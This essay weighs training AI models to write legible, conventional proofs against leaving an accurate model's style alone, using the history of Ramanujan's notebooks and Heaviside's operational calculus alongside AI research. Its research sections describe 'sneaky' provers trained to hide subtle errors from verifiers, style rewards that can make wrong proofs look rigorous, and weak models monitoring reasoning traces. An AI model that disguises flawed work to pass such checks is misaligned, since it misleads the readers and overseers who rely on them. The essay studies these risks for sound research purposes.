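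A week later, OpenAI drew on this advice for its October release and promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future papers. It did not commit to a method, so it could keep the promise by training its models differently, hiring editors or having a second model rewrite the proofs. For its next release, it asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results meant. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This arrangement gets more people to read the manuscripts, but it leaves them much of the work of explanation that legible proofs are meant to reduce.

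### Writing as part of understanding

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about seventeen million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) asks what mathematicians had gained then. They could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem, but working out why the argument succeeds and where else its ideas might lead was a separate task.

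Hadari and Koberda think writing is often part of that task. As they write, authors notice new things, change their definitions and find further questions, so the labour of writing can be "partly constitutive of understanding". According to a post in the Lean community's chat archive, some of what researchers learn also shows up in the finished proof, for example in the order of the argument or a change of notation. A machine's proof can pass every test without containing any of this.

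This argument supports training models less than it may seem to. If people come to understand a proof by writing it up, they lose that benefit when a model does the writing, however conventional the result. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one by a person and one by an AI. A reader of the second can't presume that anybody has thought the ideas through. Supporters of this training can still argue more narrowly that a conventional proof is a better starting point for the people who have to write the next version.

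### Keeping the habit while people can still judge it

Training a model to write legibly requires someone to judge whether its text is clear and presents the argument faithfully. Experts can still do this for many proofs. If developers wait until models write proofs that experts can't check, they will have to rely on a model's own account of what a difficult proof does, with no good way to tell a fair simplification from a misleading one. A model that had already learned to write clearly and faithfully might continue to do so on harder problems. Kirchner and colleagues similarly suggested that legibility training could help people align models more capable than themselves.

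Readers could lose their skills too. The Leiden working group warns that broader understanding of mathematics "may be permanently lost in the process of automation". The group is worried about people's understanding, but models also depend on human writing. Tao points out that models learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries rewriting into teachable form. If writing in models' private styles filled the literature, good examples would make up a smaller share of what later models learn from.

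This part of the case is a prediction, and it could be wrong in two ways. A model that learns a habit on problems people can check might not keep it on problems they can't. Developers might also find a lost habit easy to restore, since the old papers and textbooks will still exist.

### What would have to be true

For the view to win, conventional form has to save readers more than it costs in accuracy. Suppose experts have $H$ hours, each proof takes $T$ hours to check, and a fraction $p$ of the proofs are correct. The experts read $H/T$ proofs and confirm $pH/T$ correct ones. Now suppose that training in the conventions saves $s$ hours per proof but lowers the correct fraction by $t$. The experts confirm $(p-t)H/(T-s)$, which is an improvement whenever

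$$\frac{t}{p} < \frac{s}{T}.$$

For experts to confirm more proofs, the proportional loss of accuracy has to be smaller than the proportional saving in time. If experts have 1,000 hours, each proof takes 20 hours to read, and 80% of proofs are correct, they read 50 proofs and confirm 40. If conventional writing cut the time to 16 hours per proof, they could read 62.5, and accuracy could fall to 64% before they confirmed fewer than 40.

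These invented figures depend on there being more proofs than anybody can read, as there were in October. They apply poorly to a single famous problem, because no other proof can make up for failing to solve it. They also depend on readers judging both styles equally well. If a conventional appearance makes people accept more false proofs, the real saving is smaller. If computers take over the checking entirely, the only remaining argument for keeping the conventions is what people learn from the text.

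Even a large saving wouldn't justify training the model that solves the problem if a second model could reliably rewrite its proofs afterwards.

The case also depends on human conventions remaining the best form to share. If most papers came from models that all wrote alike, readers could learn that style once, and the argument for a shared form would begin to favour the models' style. For now it favours human conventions, because existing textbooks, journals and court records use them and they don't change whenever a company releases a new model.

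## The case for leaving a correct model's style alone

An engineer who relies on a formula mostly needs it to be right. On the opposing view, developers should therefore make models as accurate as they can and accept whatever writing style results, and users should check correctness in ways that don't require a person to read the argument.

Different people have supported different parts of this view. Guo, Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained in case human patterns of thought held it back. The physicist Oliver Heaviside insisted in the 1890s that right answers were justification enough. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* suggests that readers can learn what to expect from AI proofs. Developers who reward only correct answers follow the view in practice, whether or not they would defend all of it.

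### Checking an answer without reading the argument

A user can check some answers without seeing any argument. If a model says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the user can confirm it by multiplying and doesn't need to know how the model found the factors. Engineers can substitute a solution back into its equation, and a computer can check a formal proof, as happened with Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Such checks may also be safer than reading, since Kempe's proof was clear and conventional and its readers still missed the error for eleven years.

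Testing individual cases works badly for general claims, though. In one of his notebooks, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down a formula for the number of ways to make a whole number by adding primes. There are five ways to make 10, for example: 2+2+2+2+2, 2+2+3+3, 2+3+5, 3+7 and 5+5. If $p_k$ is the $k$th prime, the formula is

$$\prod_{k\ge 1}\frac{1}{1-x^{p_k}} = 1+\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{x^{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_k}}{(1-x)(1-x^2)\cdots(1-x^k)}.$$

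The coefficient of $x^n$ on the left is the true count for $n$. In *And Free Lunch for All*, a review of the edited notebooks, Kupershmidt points out that the right side gives the same number for every $n$ from 2 to 20, but at 21 it gives 31, and the true count is 30. Ramanujan noticed and cancelled the entry, but somebody who had tested only those values from 2 to 20 would have accepted it.

Even less of a legal argument can be tested, because no calculation can confirm that a court read a statute correctly. How widely the case for leaving style alone applies therefore depends on how much high-stakes work has a check that covers the whole claim.

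### Ramanujan's notebooks

Ramanujan grew up poor in southern India and taught himself most of his mathematics. From about 1903 he recorded his discoveries in notebooks, nearly always without proofs. *The Rogers–Ramanujan continued fraction* (2025) explains that paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate and could not afford to copy out his arguments.

In January 1913, Ramanujan sent some of his results to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. *Ramanujan's Thoughts from God* (2017) recounts that Hardy thought they had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them, but still asked for proofs. A reader who insisted on conventional form might have thrown the letter away. Hardy instead invited Ramanujan to Cambridge, and their joint work influenced number theory for the rest of the century.

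Other readers spent years supplying the missing proofs. In 1929 G. N. Watson and B. M. Wilson began editing the notebooks, a job they expected to take five years. Wilson died in 1935 and Watson gave up a few years later. Bruce Berndt started again in 1977 and published the last of five volumes in 1998, having examined 3,254 results. Kupershmidt quotes Watson as saying that one pair of formulas took him a month to prove, and that he was fairly certain his proof was almost the same as Ramanujan's. George Pólya borrowed the notebooks in 1925 and returned them within days, almost in a panic, saying that if he kept them he would never have time for results of his own.

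Readers also could not assume that everything in the notebooks was true. Hardy found that many of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false, so the imagination that had impressed him did not guarantee correct results. Berndt had to check every entry separately. Most of the errors were slips, but a few entries were seriously wrong and nobody has managed to repair them.

Some of the work took even longer to understand. Three months before his death in 1920, Ramanujan described what he called mock theta functions in a letter to Hardy. He wrote much more about them in other papers, which lay unread until George Andrews found them in a Cambridge library in 1976. In *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook*, Schneider (2012) dates the general theory behind these functions to the decade before his paper. Better writing could not have prevented all of this delay, because the papers had spent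 decades in private hands and later mathematicians had to develop the theory. But novices can still find the notebooks "jarring" because of their cryptic notation and missing context, according to *Learning from Ramanujan* (2026).

Defenders of the view can also argue that conventions may hamper a better reasoner. Mathematicians cite named theorems partly because nobody can remember or rebuild every argument from the definitions. A model may be able to, and requiring it to use the usual theorems could prevent it from finding a better argument. Defenders can cite Ramanujan, who found his results without conventional training and might have been held back by it.

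Ramanujan did get some of that training in England, where Hardy taught him to write papers that other mathematicians could review. The mathematician Ken Ono, whom Schneider interviewed, thinks that if this affected Ramanujan's creativity at all, it improved it. Ramanujan produced more than 30 papers in those years. We can't know what he would have done without the training, and a model may respond differently to it. A rule about the finished write-up also restricts a reasoner much less than a rule about how to think. To find out whether conventions hamper models, researchers have to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to follow them.

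The comparison with AI is also imperfect because Ramanujan left out his arguments, and his readers had to find proofs themselves. A model with an odd style may write out every step, so its readers would only have to follow the proof.

### Heaviside's operators

Heaviside did show his working, but he left out the conditions under which it was valid. His operational calculus turns differential equations into algebra. Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007) gives the example of a circuit with resistance $R$ and inductance $L$, to which somebody applies one volt at time zero. The current $i$ satisfies $L\,\frac{di}{dt} + Ri = 1$. Heaviside wrote $p$ for the operation $\frac{d}{dt}$ and then treated it as a number, so that $(Lp+R)\,i = 1$. He divided and expanded the result in powers of $1/p$:

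$$i=\frac{1}{R+Lp}=\frac1R\left[\frac RL\cdot\frac1p-\left(\frac RL\right)^2\frac1{p^2}+\left(\frac RL\right)^3\frac1{p^3}-\cdots\right].$$

If $p$ means differentiate, $1/p$ should mean integrate. Integrating the constant 1 from time zero, $n$ times over, gives $t^n/n!$. Putting that in place of each $1/p^n$ produces the series for

$$i=\frac1R\left(1-e^{-Rt/L}\right),$$

which is correct.

The method assumes that differentiating and integrating cancel in either order, which is true only for a function that starts at zero. Differentiating $t+5$ gives 1, and integrating that from time zero gives $t$, so the 5 is lost. If the circuit already carries a current $I_0$, the calculation leaves out the term $I_0e^{-Rt/L}$. Heaviside generally worked on circuits that started at rest, so he got the right answers. Someone who used his method on a circuit that didn't start at rest could get a wrong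 one.

The Royal Society printed the first two parts of Oliver Heaviside's paper on operators in 1893, but sent the third to a referee, William Burnside. The Society's catalogue entry for *Referee's report by William Burnside* (1894) records that he criticised the mathematical method and recommended against publication. He also wanted Heaviside to remove a remark about "Quaternian professors" in case it caused offence. According to the entry for *Letter from Oliver Heaviside* (1894), Heaviside rejected the idea that the paper was not worth printing, and preferred to publish it elsewhere. A version appeared in one of his books.

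Historians disagree about the reason for the rejection. Bruce Hunt, in Physics Today's *Oliver Heaviside a first rate oddity*, says that pure mathematicians objected to Heaviside's cavalier use of divergent series, whose sums do not approach a fixed value as more terms are added. J. L. B. Cooper, in *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), argues that the rejection had nothing to do with symbolic methods, which mathematicians in Britain and France had known before Heaviside was born. Both accounts can be right if Burnside objected to the series more than to the symbolic methods.

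One of these series describes the current entering a certain kind of transmission line. With $x$ proportional to the time since the voltage came on, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi x}}\left(1+\frac{1}{8x}+\frac{1^2\cdot 3^2}{2!\,(8x)^2}+\frac{1^2\cdot 3^2\cdot 5^2}{3!\,(8x)^3}+\cdots\right).$$

At $x=2$ the correct value is 0.309. The series gets there and then leaves again:

| Terms added | Result |
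|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.309 |
| 7 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.338 |
| 13 | 0.653 |

Heaviside knew to stop at the smallest term, which here is the fifth, and he checked his work with long numerical calculations. But his readers needed to know how large the error could be. Carson (1926), in *The Heaviside Operational Calculus*, reports that Heaviside seems to have thought the error was always smaller than the last term kept, which is "certainly not true in general". The rule holds for some problems, but for others the series is meaningless over a range of times, and for a few it converges. Heaviside did not tell his readers how to distinguish these cases.

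The repair began about 1916, when Thomas Bromwich and K. W. Wagner published justifications of the method. Carson, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T, gave another. If $H(p)$ is the expression by which Heaviside divided ($R+Lp$ in the circuit above) and $h(t)$ is the solution, then

$$\frac{1}{p\,H(p)}=\int_0^\infty h(t)\,e^{-pt}\,dt.$$

Here $p$ is a number with positive real part, so a reader can check each step by ordinary calculus. Carson could then derive Heaviside's rules and say when they applied. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930) describes the foundation as "quite secure and logical" by then, but says parts of the theory were still unclear, including the treatment of the series. According to *On the role of Giovanni Giorgi in the history of operational methods* (2026), the usual justification after Gustav Doetsch's work in the 1930s was the Laplace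 transform, which is the integral in Carson's equation. Goldberg and Vinciguerra have now formalised the transform too, in *A Formalization of the Laplace Transform and Its Inversion in Lean 4* (2026).

The basic repair took more than twenty years, and the standard form took about forty. Heaviside complained that the delay was unreasonable, asking "Shall I refuse my dinner" because he did not understand digestion. He had a point, since the method was useful and a referee had helped to keep part of it out of a leading journal. An earlier paper by Carson, also called *The Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1922), still described the methods as important but "not widely known". But engineers who used them lacked the conditions that would have let them recognize a wrong answer.

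AI might make such repairs much faster. If a model can supply a missing condition or proof in minutes, the decades that Bromwich and Berndt's readers waited are a poor guide to how long a repair would take today. But someone still has to notice that a condition is missing. It is also easy to generalize too much from two people we remember because so much of their unproved work turned out to be right. Many others must have sent mathematicians unproved claims that were worthless.

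### Conventions that changed

The history of divergent series also supports the argument that today's conventions are partly an accident of timing. *Divergent Series and Asymptotic Expansions, 1850-1900* (Davison, 2023) describes how mathematicians used these series freely in the eighteenth century, then became wary of them. Abel called them "the invention of the devil" in 1828, but by about 1920 they were respectable again. A model trained in 1828 to avoid whatever careful mathematicians disapproved of would have avoided a very useful technique.

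Conventions also differ between fields. *On the Analyticity of Laguerre Series* (2008) calls divergent series indispensable in physics, but says the way physicists use them is unlikely to satisfy rigorous mathematicians. A developer who wanted a model to write conventionally would have to decide whose conventions to teach.

What brought the series back was a clearer statement of what they promise. George Stokes used them successfully from about 1850, and justified them mainly by showing that his numbers matched experiments. Davison could find nobody who developed his method further. Then in 1886 Henri Poincaré and Thomas Stieltjes each published a systematic treatment. In Poincaré's definition, a series in powers of $1/x$ represents a function $f$ if, for each fixed $n$,

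$$x^n\,\bigl(f(x)-S_n(x)\bigr)\to 0 \quad\text{as } x\to\infty,$$

where $S_n$ is the sum up to the $1/x^n$ term. For convergence, a reader fixes $x$ and lets $n$ grow. Here the reader fixes $n$ and lets $x$ grow, so the later terms can do as they like.

Mathematicians dropped the ban on divergent series but kept the older rule that writers must state what they are claiming and under what conditions. That is a reason to train models to follow rules like this one and to care less about other conventions. Developers also replace their models every few months, so they could revise outdated conventions. The risk of making a convention permanent would be greater if models came to write most papers and people learned the conventions from them. Whether the argument succeeds depends on whether developers can reward the lasting rules without also imposing current fashions.

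### Whether readers can learn a new style

People can learn unfamiliar styles, as engineers eventually learned Heaviside's and mathematicians learned Bourbaki's. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with a standard English translation, and suggests that the AI proofs follow "a different but partly predictable convention". Mathematicians who know that a model tends to go back to the definitions could expect this and check the longer derivation instead of looking for the familiar theorem. On this account, some writing seems bad to readers now only because it is unfamiliar, and it should become easier to read with practice.

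No readers took part in that study, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis. The paper also predicts that proofs that repeatedly refer back to distant results will be harder to read. A reader who expects an indirect proof still has just as much to read.

Another problem is that style varies from model to model. The models shared some habits, but GPT-6 Astra took a different route from the human proof in 161 of 465 cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 34. Readers who had got used to one might have to start again with the other, or with its successor. Even a stable style can be too hard to follow, as Mochizuki's has been for most number theorists since 2012.

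Researchers could test this by having mathematicians practise on one model's proofs, some with planted errors, and measuring whether they get faster and catch more of the errors. They could then repeat the test with a newer model to see whether the skill carries over.

### Rewarding the appearance of rigour

Rewarding style could also teach a model to look rigorous when it is wrong. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds 0.2 for a proof that cites a reason at every step. On a hard problem, all four of the model's attempts are wrong, but two of them earn the style bonus. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.1, so GRPO gives those two wrong proofs +1 each, the same as the right answers got in the earlier example. Without the bonus, all four attempts would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them.

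Changing a model's style could also make errors harder for readers to notice. In the false proof that all horses are the same color, the false sentence about overlapping groups comes with no reason, which gives a careful checker a clue. A model that had learned to give a reason for everything might add "by the overlap property" and remove that clue.

A developer can avoid the first problem by giving the bonus only to correct answers. The four wrong attempts would then all score 0 again. This doesn't help when a faulty argument reaches the right answer, because the bonus would still reward its style. It would be safer to reward proofs that let a checker tell good steps from bad ones, provided the model can't learn to fool the checker. Leaving style alone doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a model trained on human proofs has already seen millions of examples of how rigour looks.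 To settle the matter, researchers would need to plant the same errors in proofs written with and without style training, and count how many errors readers catch in each.

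## What legible reasoning costs in accuracy

The best-known estimate of this loss of accuracy comes from an experiment that Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2024. They trained a model on school mathematics problems, and it got about 80% right when they rewarded only correct answers, but about 60% when they also rewarded solutions that a weaker model could check. Kirchner's team called this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives these rounded figures; the original paper shows the results only in graphs.

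Accuracy fell by twenty percentage points, a large loss, in that experiment, where the model had to work out its answers in the same text that readers checked. Later experiments suggest that such losses come more from restricting how a model works out an answer than from restricting how it presents one.

### How the prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4 family, a prover that wrote solutions and a verifier that scored how convincing each one was. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had taken about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. The prover was instructed to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it had to solve the problem. In the sneaky role, it had to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, while keeping the explanation as coherent as possible.

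Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A program already knew the right answers, so it could mark the verifier's judgments.
2. The prover then practised both roles against that verifier, using reinforcement learning.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that had fooled the verifier, went into the training material for the next verifier. Both models then started again from their original state.

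A trick that fooled one verifier was therefore less likely to fool the next, and the sneaky prover had to look for another.

The reward depended on the verifier's score and on whether the solution suited the role. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem and their scores average 0:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | −3 |
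| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution that scores no better than average gets −1, so a correct but unconvincing solution is penalised as much as a hopeless one. This may explain some of the lost accuracy. Kirchner's team also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution without judging whether it was right. A verifier that does this learns nothing about errors, and the same could happen to a person who comes to associate a certain style with good work.

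The game is designed to produce checkability, which combines completeness and soundness. Let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's verdict on solution $z$ to problem $x$, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solution $h(x)$ is always correct and $v(x,h(x))=1$. Soundness means that $v(x,s(x))=0$ whenever a prover $s$ of the same kind gives a wrong solution. Kirchner's team proved that both conditions hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, so the theorem explains the game's design but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

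Kim and Lee object that this version of completeness mixes up accuracy and checkability, because a prover fails it just by getting a problem wrong, even if its correct solutions are perfectly checkable. They require only that the verifier accept every correct solution, which lets researchers measure the two separately.

The game also needed a verifier of the right size. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing. At a ten-thousandth, it became unstable. One prover, asked the age of a girl's father, repeated "this means" over and over and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not get harder to fool. Kirchner's team could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. But they thought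 that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If they are right, developers can't assume that any available model can stand in for human readers.

### Solutions that people struggled to check

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer.

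The researchers then asked 75 people to judge equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments. The raters were slower and less accurate on the answer-only solutions than on those the model had written before this training, especially for problems that the model often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports nearly twice as many errors on the answer-only solutions.

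The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds of the game. By the end, raters judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, even though the prover had learned from the verifier alone, with no human feedback on clarity. OpenAI reports that the prover kept half of the accuracy gain from answer-only training. Since the prover reached 60% and answer-only training reached 80%, the original model would have been at about 40%.

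The sneaky prover's mistakes became less obvious. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, a sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, another gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication in the second solution is right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it. To find the mistake, the reader has to go back to the problem, where Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

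The paper's abstract also reports that people got worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. This finding is much weaker than the one about helpful solutions, because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten raters, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or learning from earlier rounds may have distorted the trend. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

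They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. In each round the prover eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and the team stopped training when its accuracy fell below 20%. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. The pilot found no clear improvement in how well people judged these solutions.

These findings are out of date for current models. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solved 96% of a sample of such problems when it reasoned step by step, so there is little accuracy left to lose on them. The 2024 test also used a single set of problems with known answers, and its 45-second task is very different from work on a research proof, which may take a specialist weeks. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026),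 researchers have mostly used these games to make solutions easier for weaker models to check. The 2024 test is still the main evidence about people.

### One text with two uses

Kirchner's prover worked out its answer in the same text that readers judged, so a reward for clarity affected both its reasoning and its presentation. Trying three methods and abandoning two might have helped the prover find more answers, but the attempts would have cluttered its solution and lowered its score. Kirchner and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too pessimistic for this reason. They could also have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the prover's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to decide when.

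Kim and Lee found an even larger gap when they ran a similar game on small open models. The original model solved 9.6% of the problems. Training for correct answers raised this to 57.0%, but training in the game raised it only to 22.3%. They suggest that the prover may have lost accuracy partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. Their remedy is to have a second model rewrite a finished solution. Their solver was Llama 2, a 2023 model, and they had no human raters.

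Rewarding legibility doesn't always lower accuracy. Kirchner found a loss of twenty points, but accuracy held up when Yu and colleagues rewarded a small model for reasoning that a second model could use. Yu's puzzles, models and reward all differed from Kirchner's, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Current models usually write a reasoning trace separate from their final text. A rule about the trace limits how the model reasons, while a rule about the final text applies after most of the reasoning is done. To estimate how much writing conventions reduce accuracy today, we therefore need to know which of the two researchers restricted.

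### Keeping the trace in one language

The clearest tests of restricting a trace restrict which language it uses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report, describes how DeepSeek tried to stop the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero from mixing English and Chinese. The company added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. For an English question, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn an extra 0.9.

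The reward made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. In a separate test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The developers kept the reward because people preferred the result.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured a larger loss of accuracy with a cruder method. They gave an open Chinese model, QwQ-32B-Preview, 500 competition problems in Chinese. Without restrictions, it mixed languages in 77% of its responses. When they blocked it from producing English words, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some of the switches have an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" has an exact mathematical meaning, while one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can suggest "not yet defined".

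But the same restriction improved results on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam. Li's team think that the model was better at this material in Chinese but tended to switch to English anyway. Removing all the mixing would therefore lower accuracy on some questions and raise it on others. Blocking words in a finished model may also do more harm than training it to use one language, because the model can't adapt to the restriction.

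Other studies are consistent with this. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews experiments in which forcing a trace into the user's language lowered accuracy on hard reasoning tasks but helped with questions about culture. Accuracy fell most for languages with little training data. *x1* (2026) reports that results were better by less than one percentage point when a model mixed languages more, but nobody had varied the mixing on purpose.

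Developers seldom need any of these restrictions to give readers an answer in one language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models mix languages more as problems get harder, but still tend to answer in the language of the question.

### Fixing the layout of an answer

A larger dispute concerns formats such as JSON, which puts each part of an answer in a labelled field. JSON is a convention for computers rather than for mathematicians or lawyers, but a model that must fill in "known values", "approach" and "steps" is in a similar position to a student who must write an argument under fixed headings.

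*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started the dispute by reporting that format restrictions can hinder a model's reasoning, although they helped it sort items into categories. In one test, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Its accuracy was about 70% when it answered in ordinary text and below 10% when it answered in JSON.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt traced that result to bad instructions. The JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON or describe any tool. When he reran three of the tests with instructions that explained the format, the structured answers did slightly better on all three, for example 78% against 77% on school mathematics. Kurt had an interest in the result because he works for a company that makes software for structured output, but anyone can read the prompt he quotes, and it is plainly inadequate.

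Better instructions did not settle whether requiring a format reduces accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for their papers. Some of their prompts included worked examples and a full description of the format. In 144 comparisons with free-form answers from the six open models, accuracy with the required format was significantly lower in 72 and significantly higher in four. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and less came from software that forced the model to follow it.

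Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when they were only asked to use a format. Their developers may have trained them for it, but outsiders can't tell. The accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, collapsed when software forced it to write in XML. It sometimes produced the required form but filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation.

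Lee and colleagues also let the open models reason privately before they wrote the formatted answer. For Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, the average changes in accuracy were:

| Test | Without private reasoning | With private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | −5 points | +2 points |
| Competition mathematics | −8 points | +1 point |
| Logic puzzles | −11 points | +1 point |

Each figure compares formatted answers with free-form answers under the same condition. The model still had instructions to use the format, but the loss of accuracy disappeared once it could reason outside the formatted answer. This is probably because formatted answers tended to be shorter, so a model without a separate reasoning trace did less reasoning in them. This is the best evidence here that the loss of accuracy comes mainly from restricting the model's reasoning.

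Restricting the format of the final text can make the writing worse. On open-ended writing tasks, an AI judge gave lower marks to text that models wrote in LaTeX, even after the LaTeX commands were removed. Private reasoning did not help. The score of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 6.8 points without it and 8.4 with it. A model's answers can therefore stay correct while its explanations get worse because it is also handling the layout.

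Fan comes closest to testing a writing convention. In one condition, the instructions asked for ordinary prose that covered the problem, the known values, the approach, and the steps with a check on each. Another asked for the same content in JSON. On hard competition problems, the models scored:

| Model | Free prose, short instructions | Prose with required parts | Same parts in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
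| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Requiring the parts lowered Sonnet's accuracy by almost nothing and that of the two smaller models by eight or nine points. Requiring JSON lowered the smaller models' accuracy far more, although much of Haiku's loss came from a length limit that cut off its answers. Haiku recovered most of the loss when it could reason freely in the first half of its response and fill in the JSON afterwards.

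Fan concludes that a format hurts models that have no capacity to spare. That fits the table, but Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same without a format, so no one could have told from their accuracy alone which of them had capacity to spare. Results for the same model also vary between experiments. Lee's team found no loss for Haiku 4.5, using simpler formats and a problem set that included easier problems. Yuan and colleagues, whom Fan cites, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

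A required format can make even a strong model less accurate when problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on a difficult school competition in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Models have improved since, but people also give them harder problems, and models would have the least spare capacity in research mathematics. However, all of these experiments gave a model instructions that it might never have been trained to follow. Training could make a convention habitual and reduce the loss of accuracy, as it may have done for the commercial models.

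### Whether accurate models leave traces that others can follow

Developers who leave the trace alone may get traces that nobody else can use. People may not need to read the traces if the final text is good, but some developers want weaker models to monitor them for mistakes or misconduct. In March 2026, Roytburg and colleagues examined whether the traces of more accurate models are harder for weaker models to follow.

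The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. They cut each trace off at different points and had two much smaller models continue from each cut. If a small model can reach the right answer from an early cut, the trace up to that point contains a useful explanation. They averaged the small models' accuracy over all the cuts and called the average transfer utility.

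More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. Of the twelve models, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but second to last on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third on accuracy and first on transfer utility, so a model can do well on both. To check that the small models weren't simply copying answers that appeared early in a trace, the researchers removed the parts that came after the answer had appeared, and the ranking stayed much the same.

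Transfer utility also went with better monitoring in mathematics. The researchers inserted errors into traces and had a small model flag the faulty ones. Models with higher transfer utility usually produced traces that gave fewer false alarms (a correlation of 0.90). In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length, perhaps because the small model lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. Even a clear trace can't give a reader the independent knowledge needed to check its facts.

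This study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that making traces more legible would make a model less accurate. It also had no human readers, and what helps a small model may not help a person. Longer traces generally had higher transfer utility, but many of the people who looked for errors in traces for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the traces were too long, repetitive and badly organised. Some lost track when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. A referee would prefer a page without these detours to a five-thousand-word trace, even though a small model can process the longer version.

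Common training signals would not correct this by themselves. Roytburg's team tested three reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, and found that the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility among traces that reached the right answer. A developer who wants traces that weaker models can follow would have to reward that directly, and might then lose some accuracy, as happened when developers restricted the language of a trace.

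### When a less accurate model is worth having

Suppose a developer does have to choose between an accurate model and one whose solutions are easier to check. Readers act only on the answers they accept, so what matters to them is how many of those are wrong. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $r$ the share of correct answers that readers accept, and $d$ the share of wrong answers that they catch. Readers accept a fraction $ar$ of all answers correctly and $(1-a)(1-d)$ by mistake, so the error rate among accepted answers is

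$$\frac{(1-a)(1-d)}{ar+(1-a)(1-d)}.$$

Take the accuracies of 80% and 60% from 2024, and assume that readers accept 90% of correct answers from either model. Assume also that they catch half of the errors in the harder solutions and 90% of those in the legible ones. The values of $r$ and $d$ are invented, because the published results don't give them. For 100 problems:

| | Accurate model | Legible model |
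|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 60 |
| Correct answers that readers accept | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that readers accept | 10 | 4 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 12.2% | 6.9% |

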